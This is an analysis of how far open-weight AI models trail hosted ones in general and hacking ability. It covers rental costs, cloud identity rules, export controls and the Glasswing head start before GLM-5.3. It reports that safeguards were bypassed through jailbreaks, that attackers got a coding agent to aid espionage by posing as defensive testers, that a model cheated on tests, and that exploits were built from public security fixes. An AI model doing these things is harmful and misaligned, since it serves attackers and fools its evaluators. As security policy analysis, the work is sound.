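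A graphics card has to read all the active parameters from memory for every token it generates in a single stream. An RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 GB per second, and the weights of Qwen3.8 27B take up 14.6 GB at 4 bits, so the card can generate at most 1,800 ÷ 14.6 ≈ 120 tokens per second in one stream. A data centre can read the weights once to generate the next token for many streams, so it can run a hundred attempts at a problem in parallel and keep the best one. A gaming card can also run several streams, but each needs its own working memory, and there's little left after loading the weights.

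The any-size lag shows a similar effect. Counting OpenAI's Pro models, which spend more computation on each answer, makes Kimi K3's lag on Epoch AI's index about seven weeks longer.

Long reasoning also affects what users pay. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The researchers attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Yet the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. An attacker therefore pays much less each year for the same capability, but may pay as much as before for the best available.

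### What open developers choose to publish

A company that can build a strong open model can still decide to remove some of its abilities or keep the weights private. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks before publishing the model, while trying to preserve general coding skill. Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

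The filtering reduced the score on Moonshot's exploitation test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks the model failed. But K3 had scored 33.3%, so the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

Attackers could also get part of the missing sixth from another open model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. When several developers publish models of similar strength, the lag for a dangerous capability depends on the least cautious of them, so filtering by one company achieves little unless the others do it too. A well-equipped user could also train some of the missing skill back into Moonshot's model.

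A government could require other developers to adopt similar controls. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules cover published weights, they could considerably lengthen the lag for hacking capabilities, because nearly all the leading open models come from China.

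Keeping all the weights private lengthens the lag more than filtering does. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). This may not affect people with one gaming card, because Alibaba can still publish small models. Those users would lose much more if it stopped publishing models like Qwen3.8 27B. Developers can also delay a release, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

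Developers' decisions about whether to release open models are hard to predict. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026, Epoch AI was describing reports that Meta's next generation of models would be closed, and a last-minute report that Meta would eventually offer open versions. In August Meta published Muse Glimmer. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1.

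Without Chinese developers, the lag would be almost twice as long. In Raschka's December figures, the best American open model was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The American lag might have been even longer without Chinese models, because some American developers train on those models' outputs.

According to Interconnects, a ban on strong open models by any one country would probably not be effective. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running it for many customers, so a developer in another country would eventually build and publish one.

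### Forecasts of the lag

The strongest case that the lag will shrink comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who found that the catch-up time halves with each period. Their explanation is that a leading company makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. If the halving continued, open models would match the first model of the next period in two to three months. That's about as long as a training run takes, so the trend probably can't go much further. The same explanation implies that the next breakthrough will widen the gap again, at least for a while.

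Mozilla found that open models double their task length faster than hosted ones, which also suggests the lag is shrinking. However, at least one forecast that extended such trends has already failed.

In February 2026 Lambert expected the lag to stay at 6 to 9 months. By mid-2026, Interconnects expected American hosted models to pull clearly ahead, for two main reasons. Hosted companies can train on data from millions of people using their agents for real work, and developers of open models have much less of this data. Interconnects also expected Chinese open-weight companies to have trouble raising money as early as late 2026, which would affect their models 3 to 9 months later. It is too early to check that prediction.

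Epoch AI thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weaker domestic production hold back their Chinese competitors. Leading companies can also use more copies of better models to speed up their research. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap may already be widening. Epoch AI is much less sure about the period beyond three years, because China may catch up in making chips.

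Past measurements don't settle the dispute. yaroslavvb found that the lag was widest, at nearly 10 months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. But *How far behind are open models* found that it was smallest around the release of R1, less than four weeks later. The lag has therefore shrunk since that winter according to the first source and grown according to the second.

The formula from earlier gives a sense of how much a larger compute gap would matter, again assuming that software improves sixfold a year and training compute grows fourfold:

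| Leader's compute advantage | Lag |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 months |
| 10 times | 9 months |
| 20 times | 11 months |
| 100 times | 17 months |

Doubling a tenfold compute advantage adds less than three months to the lag, and even a hundredfold advantage leaves it under a year and a half. So if those growth rates hold, the compute gap alone is unlikely to produce a lag of several years. A lag that long would probably require the leading open developers to stop publishing and no one to replace them. A lag close to zero is also unlikely while hosted companies keep such a large compute advantage. For the next two years, a lag of between four months and a year is a reasonable expectation for open models of any size.

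## Which users are delayed, and by how much

The any-size lag applies to anyone with access to a very large open model, and by late 2026 that access costs very little. People who rely on their own gaming computers wait longer, and a government with skilled hackers may hardly wait at all.

### What it costs to run GLM-5.3

Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights at 8 bits per parameter, so they take up about 743 GB. Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out servers, recommends eight Nvidia H200s, which are data-centre cards with 141 GB of memory each. A 4-bit version made by volunteers fits on four. These were Spheron's prices on November 27, 2026:

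| Rented hardware | Weights stored at | Price per hour | Price for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s, on demand | 8 bits | $38.96 | $935 |
| 8 H200s, spot | 8 bits | $26.80 | $643 |
| 4 H200s, on demand | 4 bits | $19.48 | $468 |
| 4 H200s, spot | 4 bits | $13.40 | $322 |

Spot servers are cheaper because the company can take them back at short notice. Other vendors list similar or lower prices. In September, immers.cloud offered four H200s for $19.25 an hour on its *GLM-5.3* page. GMI Cloud's *Where to Run GLM-5 Inference in the Cloud* advertises H200s at $2.60 an hour each, or $20.80 for eight.

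An RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at launch, enough to rent Spheron's eight-card server for 51 hours. Spheron bills by the minute after a 20-minute minimum, so a short trial costs about $13. Most people who can afford the hardware to run small models can therefore also afford to run large ones, at least briefly. A competent programmer could follow Spheron's five-step setup instructions.

Many users don't even need to rent a server, because other companies run open models on their own machines and charge by the token, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for theirs. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to such companies, and its page *Z.ai* (2026) lists 35 of them for GLM-5.3. A common price is $4.40 per million output tokens, and the lowest is about $1.50. The French company Mistral hosted the previous version unmodified, according to its page *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), and now directs customers to GLM-5.3.

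A private server costs far more per token. Spheron estimates that eight H200s write 150 to 200 tokens a second. At 175 tokens a second and $38.96 an hour, a million tokens cost $62, or 14 times the common price from a host. (A server that handles many requests at once would do better.)

The extra money buys privacy. A company that hosts an open model can log requests, ask for identification and ban customers, much as Anthropic can. But someone banned by one host can try the other 34, so these controls are only as strong as those of the least careful host.

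The models' licences add little delay. Interconnects notes that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that host the model to sign a commercial agreement. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review by Z.ai, but only for hosting businesses with more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Criminals with a private copy can ignore these licences.

### From one gaming card to a state

How long an attacker waits depends on more than money. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how far ahead they plan. Infrastructure and money determine which open models attackers can run, while skill and knowledge affect how good a model they need.

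Someone with one gaming card waits out the one-GPU lag, which is probably nine to thirteen months for practical work. Many people choose to accept this delay. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run their own models. Members valued privacy, reliability and freedom from censorship, but they struggled with limited hardware, fragmented software and models that performed worse than hosted ones. The posts end in January 2025, and small models have improved a great deal since. Criminals have more reason than hobbyists to want privacy, but they also have more reason to pay for a server when a job needs one.

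Someone with several cards falls in between. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion parameters, takes up 160 GB at 4 bits, so six gaming cards could hold it with some room for working memory. To run it at higher precision, Spheron rents out eight 96 GB workstation cards for $8.88 an hour. Those eight cards also have enough memory for the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3. Buying the hardware for GLM-5.3 instead would take at least 12 gaming cards, which would cost about $24,000 at the launch price, plus machines to put them in.

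States may not need to wait for an open model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations by presenting the work to it as defensive security testing. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and had to check the model's findings because some were made up. Anthropic's controls let the company detect the campaign once it was under way, but didn't delay its start.

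A state can also turn to developers in its own country. If it could demand copies of their models, it would get them earlier, or in a more dangerous form, than people who have to wait for the public release. Z.ai was selling access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights, and Moonshot had a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking ability than the one it released.

Attackers with fewer resources sometimes get round the checks on hosted models too. They may use other people's accounts, go through resellers, or lie about who they are and what they are doing. Those who succeed are delayed by less than the any-size lag, although the developer may still notice and cut them off.

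### The most that checks on rented servers could add

Suppose that every company that rents out servers or hosts open models checked its customers perfectly. A criminal who failed the checks couldn't use a large open model when it came out, and would have to wait for an equally capable one that runs at home. So the checks could add at most:

extra delay = one-GPU lag − any-size lag

The extra delay for users with a single card is the time between the first open model with the capability and the first one that fits on a single card. This difference doesn't depend on when a hosted model reached the capability, because both lags are measured from that date.

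GLM-5.2, for example, came out on June 16, 2026, and two months later Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of it on the Intelligence Index. If the index is right, perfect checks would have kept criminals from that level of ability for only about two more months. But the index probably overstates how close the small model is. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card lists a score of 81.0 for GLM-5.2, eight points higher than the score Qwen reports for Qwen3.8 27B, so perfect checks would still have been keeping criminals from GLM-5.2's level of command-line ability in August.

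The same subtraction with the other lags gives:

| Measure | Any-size lag | One-GPU lag | Most that checks on rented servers could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, public tests | 4 to 6 months | 5.5 to 9 months | About 1.5 to 3 months |
| General ability, private tests | 8 to 10 months | 9 to 13 months | About 1 to 3 months |
| General ability, standing lag in early December 2026 | 3 months | 9 months | About 6 months |
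| Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 months | A little over 6 months | About 1 to 2 months |
| Hacking, whole attacks | About 7 months | Over a year | 5 months or more |

The top two rows show the difference between the low estimates and the difference between the high estimates, because whatever makes one lag look too short probably does the same to the other. The one-GPU figures for private tests and for hacking are educated guesses. The December row compares two different indices.

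For most purposes, checks on the developer's own service delay users by roughly half a year, and perfect checks on rented servers would add another one to six months. Real checks would add less, because some criminals would pass them with a false identity and others would buy a dozen graphics cards instead of renting. The checks wouldn't delay people who already run everything at home.

This limit concerns whether someone can carry out an attack at all, not how often. A single gaming card might take about 43 hours to make one attempt at AISI's simulated network, while a large enough rented cluster could make hundreds of attempts in that time. Checks on large rentals could therefore reduce the number of attacks even after a model that runs on one GPU can carry one out.

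### Identity rules for cloud companies

Criminals probably face little or none of this extra delay now, because no general US rule appears to make companies verify who rents their servers. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed know-your-customer (KYC) duties for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, but only for their foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*). The companies would also have to report foreigners who use their servers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

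The Commerce Department seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as a proposal. In May 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from an identity-checking company, said the final version was still to come. Companies would have a year to comply after the rule was issued, so even if the department issued it in December 2026, it wouldn't bind anyone until December 2027. By then, a model running on a single gaming card will probably match the large open models that people rent servers for today.

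The rule also might not cover companies that host open models. The proposal applies to services on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". That clearly includes Spheron's servers, where a customer can install anything. But someone who sends prompts to a host's copy of GLM-5.3 installs nothing, because the host has already chosen the model. On a plain reading, the host wouldn't have to check that person.

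Legal commentators disagree about how broad the definition is. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* says it appears to cover a relatively narrow range of services, while Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance Scrutiny on Foreign Access to US Infrastructure* calls it expansive. Even read broadly, the definition wouldn't cover a European company that serves an open model from its own machines.

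Other US measures deal mainly with China's access to computing power. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the government has made KYC checks a condition of some licences to export chips to China. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

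Until November 19, 2026, export controls didn't stop a data centre from renting computing power to customers who couldn't legally buy the chips, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. Under a rule that took effect that day, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to firms based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. That is about 750 H200s, over 90 times as many as GLM-5.3 needs.

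According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent anyone from using data centres in third countries to get round chip restrictions. It might slow down Chinese developers who train models abroad, which would lengthen the any-size lag, but it does nothing to identify a criminal who rents eight cards for a weekend.

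### Defenders who have to wait

Access controls also delay honest people. Vetted defenders get the permissive versions of the best hosted models early, while everyone else gets the public version. The public version is still a lot of help. The ordinary GPT-5.5, for example, offered to write a scanner for the React flaw. A volunteer who maintains a small software library can use hosted models to find and fix many bugs on launch day. But to prove that a flaw is exploitable, a volunteer with no professional role to show OpenAI may have to wait for an open model, which criminals can download the same day.

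Some defenders wait longer than criminals, who can rent a server. A hospital that doesn't let its code or records leave the building can't use any of the 35 hosts, and if its only suitable machine has one gaming card, its delay is the one-GPU lag. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) suggests that organisations with sensitive code may want to run an open model locally, but notes that they then have to handle logging, monitoring and access control themselves.

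Small organisations also lack the tools and staff to get the most out of a model. In a test by the security company Semgrep, reported by eWeek, GLM-5.2 scored 39% at finding a type of flaw that lets users open other people's records. Two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53 to 61%. For this task, a good system around the model made more difference than access to a newer model. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly say that organisations with old systems and little money face better-equipped attackers but can't easily use AI defences.

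In June 2026, foreign governments and companies learned that they could lose even the public version of a hosted model. A Commerce Department letter of June 12 required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working in the US, which led Anthropic to switch off both models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that legal commentators considered this the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. The government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Some businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually with no remedy under their contracts.

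How long foreigners waited depended on which model they needed. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards. A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Apart from these groups, only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5, so a foreign government outside the trusted group didn't know when or whether it would get access.

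The 19 days without Fable 5 probably did little harm to most defenders' security. Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models, and attackers lost Fable 5 too. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think the danger lies in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. But a ministry that had come to depend on Fable 5 to check its software would have lost it overnight, and would have to plan for losing it again.

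Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one form of insurance, alongside negotiated guarantees of access. They warn that China could restrict its developers' future models too. A government that has already downloaded GLM-5.3 could keep using it, but might have to wait a long time for anything better.

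## What defenders did with the months before GLM-5.3

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build working attacks on software without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public and instead launched Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in defence (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Anthropic considered similarly capable at hacking. The months in between are the clearest real case so far of a preparation window.

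### A window of 143 days

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Two weeks after the announcement was August 28, and counting to that day gives:

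April 7 to August 28 = 143 days, or 4.7 months

Z.ai held back its weights for a tenth of that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register to use the models that are best at exploits. Still, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

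Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, and it works badly. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but GLM-5.3 refused none of the hacking tasks that Irregular gave it either, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). So the two weeks may have helped Z.ai's security partners, but they did little to make the published model safe.

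The 143 days apply to attackers who can buy or rent a server. Attackers with only one gaming card were still waiting when the weights came out, because GLM-5.3 is far too large to run on it. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026), jyn estimates that the hardware to run the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash at home costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, and warns that Glasswing is running out of time. A keen hobbyist could afford that hardware, but Flash is also too large for one card. If the one-GPU lag for whole attacks is over a year, someone with a single card will have to wait until at least April 2027 for a model equal to Mythos Preview.

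### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

The window closed on August 28 only if GLM-5.3 was about as good as the model that Glasswing's members had. Fasano and colleagues wrote on September 29 that similarly capable models had arrived, and that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits on its own. The hosting company Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain the difference.

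CAISI published its own assessment on September 17. Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That ranking covers only open-weight models, so GLM-5.3 could still be some way behind Mythos Preview.

Several other measures put GLM-5.3 behind Mythos Preview. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of 41 browser flaws. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 points out of 16 (60%) on its own and 9.90 (62%) with occasional hints from a person. The real gap may be wider, because Z.ai credited GLM-5.3 with everything it achieved on a flaw across three rounds of testing.

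In Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the 13 scenarios, so its average success rate was at most 3 ÷ 13, or 23%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists averages on Irregular's benchmark of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. So GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos Preview at whole attacks, assuming that Irregular didn't change the scenarios between the tests.

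| Measure | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 | – |
| ExploitBench, average score | 54.4% | 60 to 62% | 78.0% |
| Irregular's scenarios, average success | At most 23% | 29.2% | 36.7% |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | 160 | 165 | – |

Z.ai's announcement compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. The result most favorable to GLM-5.3 was on CyberGym, where it scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Epoch AI considers this test essentially saturated, so a tie is weak evidence that the models are equally capable. The test also gives the model a description of each flaw and asks for an input that triggers it, which is easier than finding the flaw.

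A timed test of the models' ability to build attacks showed a much clearer gap between the two. In two hours, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 181. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247, so Mythos 5 gained more from the extra time. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview would probably have scored a little lower.

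The five-point gap on the hacking index may represent several months of progress. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Because the two hosted models came out in the same month, roughly four months of ordinary progress separated them. In October's data, GLM-5.3 was slightly below GPT-5.5. If open models improved from that level at the trend rate, one would match Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. This estimate is rough because the 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend was 3 to 13 months.

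Mythos Preview also had two versions, which confused earlier comparisons. Epoch AI explains that some testers had an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. Glasswing's members got a much stronger one. GLM-5.3 probably came close to the early version but didn't quite reach the one defenders were using.

The low estimate of the window is 143 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, may have been the first open model to match Mythos Preview, in which case the window was 211 days, or just under seven months. For many kinds of attack, the shorter estimate is still more useful, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to carry out the attack.

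### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing enabled trusted defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it and written a fix, and users have installed that fix. Even if nine in ten flaws got through each step, only 7,290 out of 10,000 would be gone from users' machines. The 10,000 figure counts only vulnerabilities found, and reliable totals for the later steps are hard to find.

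The best indirect evidence on fixes comes from the public register in which companies and researchers list vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted entries rated high or critical from 21 notable organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. It expected more to follow because entries take time to appear. A software company usually publishes an entry for its own product once it has a fix, so the rise suggests that companies confirmed and fixed many flaws within weeks rather than just collecting reports. The entries don't show how many users installed the fixes.

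Some of Glasswing's members described large gains:

- Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. That's at least 17 times the usual speed.
- Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but said it found no new classes of flaw.
- Cloudflare found that the model could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack, which helped it decide which minor bugs to fix.

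The maintainers of curl, a code library for transferring data, were less impressed with Mythos Preview, which found one real flaw of low severity and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools the project already used. Curl is one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, so it may have had fewer flaws left to find than most software does.

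It's also unclear how much of the rise in fixes was due to the model. Anthropic offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million in credits, and defenders with that budget might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that AISLE also claimed in June that its own system beat Mythos in several tests. However, AISLE sells a competing product, and recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. But Z.ai also says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total are of high or critical severity. Axios reported that total on the day Z.ai announced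 GLM-5.3.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them. For defenders, Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. A model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, so maintainers spend less time investigating false reports.

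If weaker models could find many of the same flaws, attackers could have found them too, without waiting for GLM-5.3. In that case, the fixes were useful even against criminals using last year's models. But some of Glasswing's benefit would also have come from paying people to look for flaws, which a government or company could have done without exclusive access to a model.

### Attacks built from published fixes

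Attackers can also study every fix during the patch gap, the time between the fix becoming public and reaching users' machines. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Firefox experiment that Lee reported. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacker's web page could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who visited it with one of those versions, even if they clicked on nothing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

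At about $1,000 per version and one version a week, an attacker could stay up to date for about $52,000 a year, but getting started costs more. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment and trying things out. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker couldn't have started with $1,000 and no preparation. That amount could be enough for a criminal group that had already made the initial investment or copied someone else's work.

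The six successes are also less independent than they look, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw revealed by a fix with the same unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, the day after their test period ended. They expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder. If GLM-5.3 has to find a new second flaw for every version, the cost per attack could be much more than $1,000.

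Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues didn't find this very reassuring, because an attempt might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot was about to release.

Mozilla's practical response was to fix the flaw and to release updates every week, as Google now does with Chrome. A simple calculation indicates how much weekly updates help. Suppose a browser updates every C days, fixes become public at random times in between, and an attacker needs t days to build an attack from a fix. Then:

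share of fixes that an attacker can use before they ship = (C − t) ÷ C

average time that users are exposed = (C − t)² ÷ 2C

| Time between updates | Time to build the attack | Fixes usable before they ship | Average exposure per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 days | 93% | 12 days |
| 1 week | 2 days | 71% | 1.8 days |
| 1 week | 12 hours | 93% | 3 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 50% | 3 hours |

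Updating weekly instead of every four weeks cuts the exposure by about 85% if the attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an attack. Some exposure remains, and it is longer if the attacker works faster. The real exposure is probably longer than the table shows, because some users install updates late and a fix may spend time in a test version before it ships. However, most fixes don't lead to a usable attack.

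Defenders have other options besides speed. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, and not publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping code private offers only partial protection, since AI is getting better at reconstructing source code from a finished program. Anthropic has already used Mythos to demonstrate this kind of attack on Windows. Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether open models can do the same.

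This experiment also implies that the benefit of finding the 10,000 flaws depended on when the fixes reached users. A fix that reached users before August 28 protected them from attackers with GLM-5.3, but those attackers could work from a fix published later to target users who hadn't yet installed it. Defenders who found a flaw in May and published the fix in October therefore lost part of the benefit of finding it early.

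### Attacks after the release

In April, some people warned of a disaster if criminals got hold of a model like Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026) collects several of these warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* The podcast host Rob Wiblin said criminals having one "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

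No disaster followed in the first weeks after Z.ai published the weights. On October 6, more than a month later, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. In his view, attacks would have accelerated, but the risk would not have reached a completely new level.

The first part of the argument is stronger than the second. A quiet September is good evidence that GLM-5.3 didn't cause an immediate catastrophe. It doesn't show what would have happened if the same model had been available in April, when attackers could have targeted software that Glasswing's members hadn't yet fixed. If Glasswing worked, we would expect September to be quiet. Attackers also need time to build tools around a new model, and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

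October was much worse. Lambert describes a rush of critical flaws in popular software, including one in GitLab and another that researchers called PHP2Shell, and people began calling the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. On October 30 Lambert said he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He added that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software.

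Attackers used AI in some of these cases, according to three 2026 articles from The Hacker News. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used an AI-assisted method to take full control of 25 servers. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* reports signs of AI agents in an attack on a European government body, in which the intruders reached scrambled passwords and the secrets used for its two-step logins. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* describes ransomware criminals who used AI, approving its steps themselves, in a campaign that targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

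Signs of AI in an attack don't prove that the attacker used GLM-5.3 or any other open model. An attacker can use a hosted model by lying about the purpose, as the state-sponsored group did with Anthropic's coding agent in 2025. The evidence of open software is stronger in a case from before GLM-5.3's weights were public. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, according to Axios, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent is software that directs a model, and that model can be hosted.

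As of October 6, Donweb knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. That's weak evidence of safety, since investigators may learn which model an attacker used only if the attacker leaves files behind.

Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, a criminal would have to set up a malicious web page, get people to visit it with the right version of the browser and then profit from the stolen files. Criminals already know how to do these things, so the extra work probably slows them down more than it stops them. But it helps explain why a model that can build exploits didn't lead to mass theft within a month.

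### Who got the head start

Anthropic argues that Glasswing gave defenders a head start before malicious actors had a similarly capable model. The evidence supports a modest version of this claim. Defenders had at least 143 days, they found thousands of flaws, and companies fixed many of them. The number of attacks this prevented is unknown. PHP2Shell came to light about six months after Glasswing began, so serious flaws remained despite the head start.

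The head start was only over open models. Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a hosted model with safeguards. Epoch AI notes that this didn't lead to a catastrophe either, although the model was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that the controls on hosted models work, but it could also mean that the capability was less dangerous than people feared.

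Z.ai objects that limited access leaves most defenders out. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote when it announced GLM-5.3, calling for an "open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model, and its published weights let any company with a server do its own scanning. Z.ai admitted that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model after publishing the weights. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too, but think its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

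Defenders outside Glasswing had much less time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 80 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The US government's order took it off the market for 19 of those days, leaving 61. Even when it was available, Fable 5's classifiers sent cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. An ordinary company therefore had about two months with a restricted version of the model, while Glasswing's members had nearly five months with its hacking skills available.

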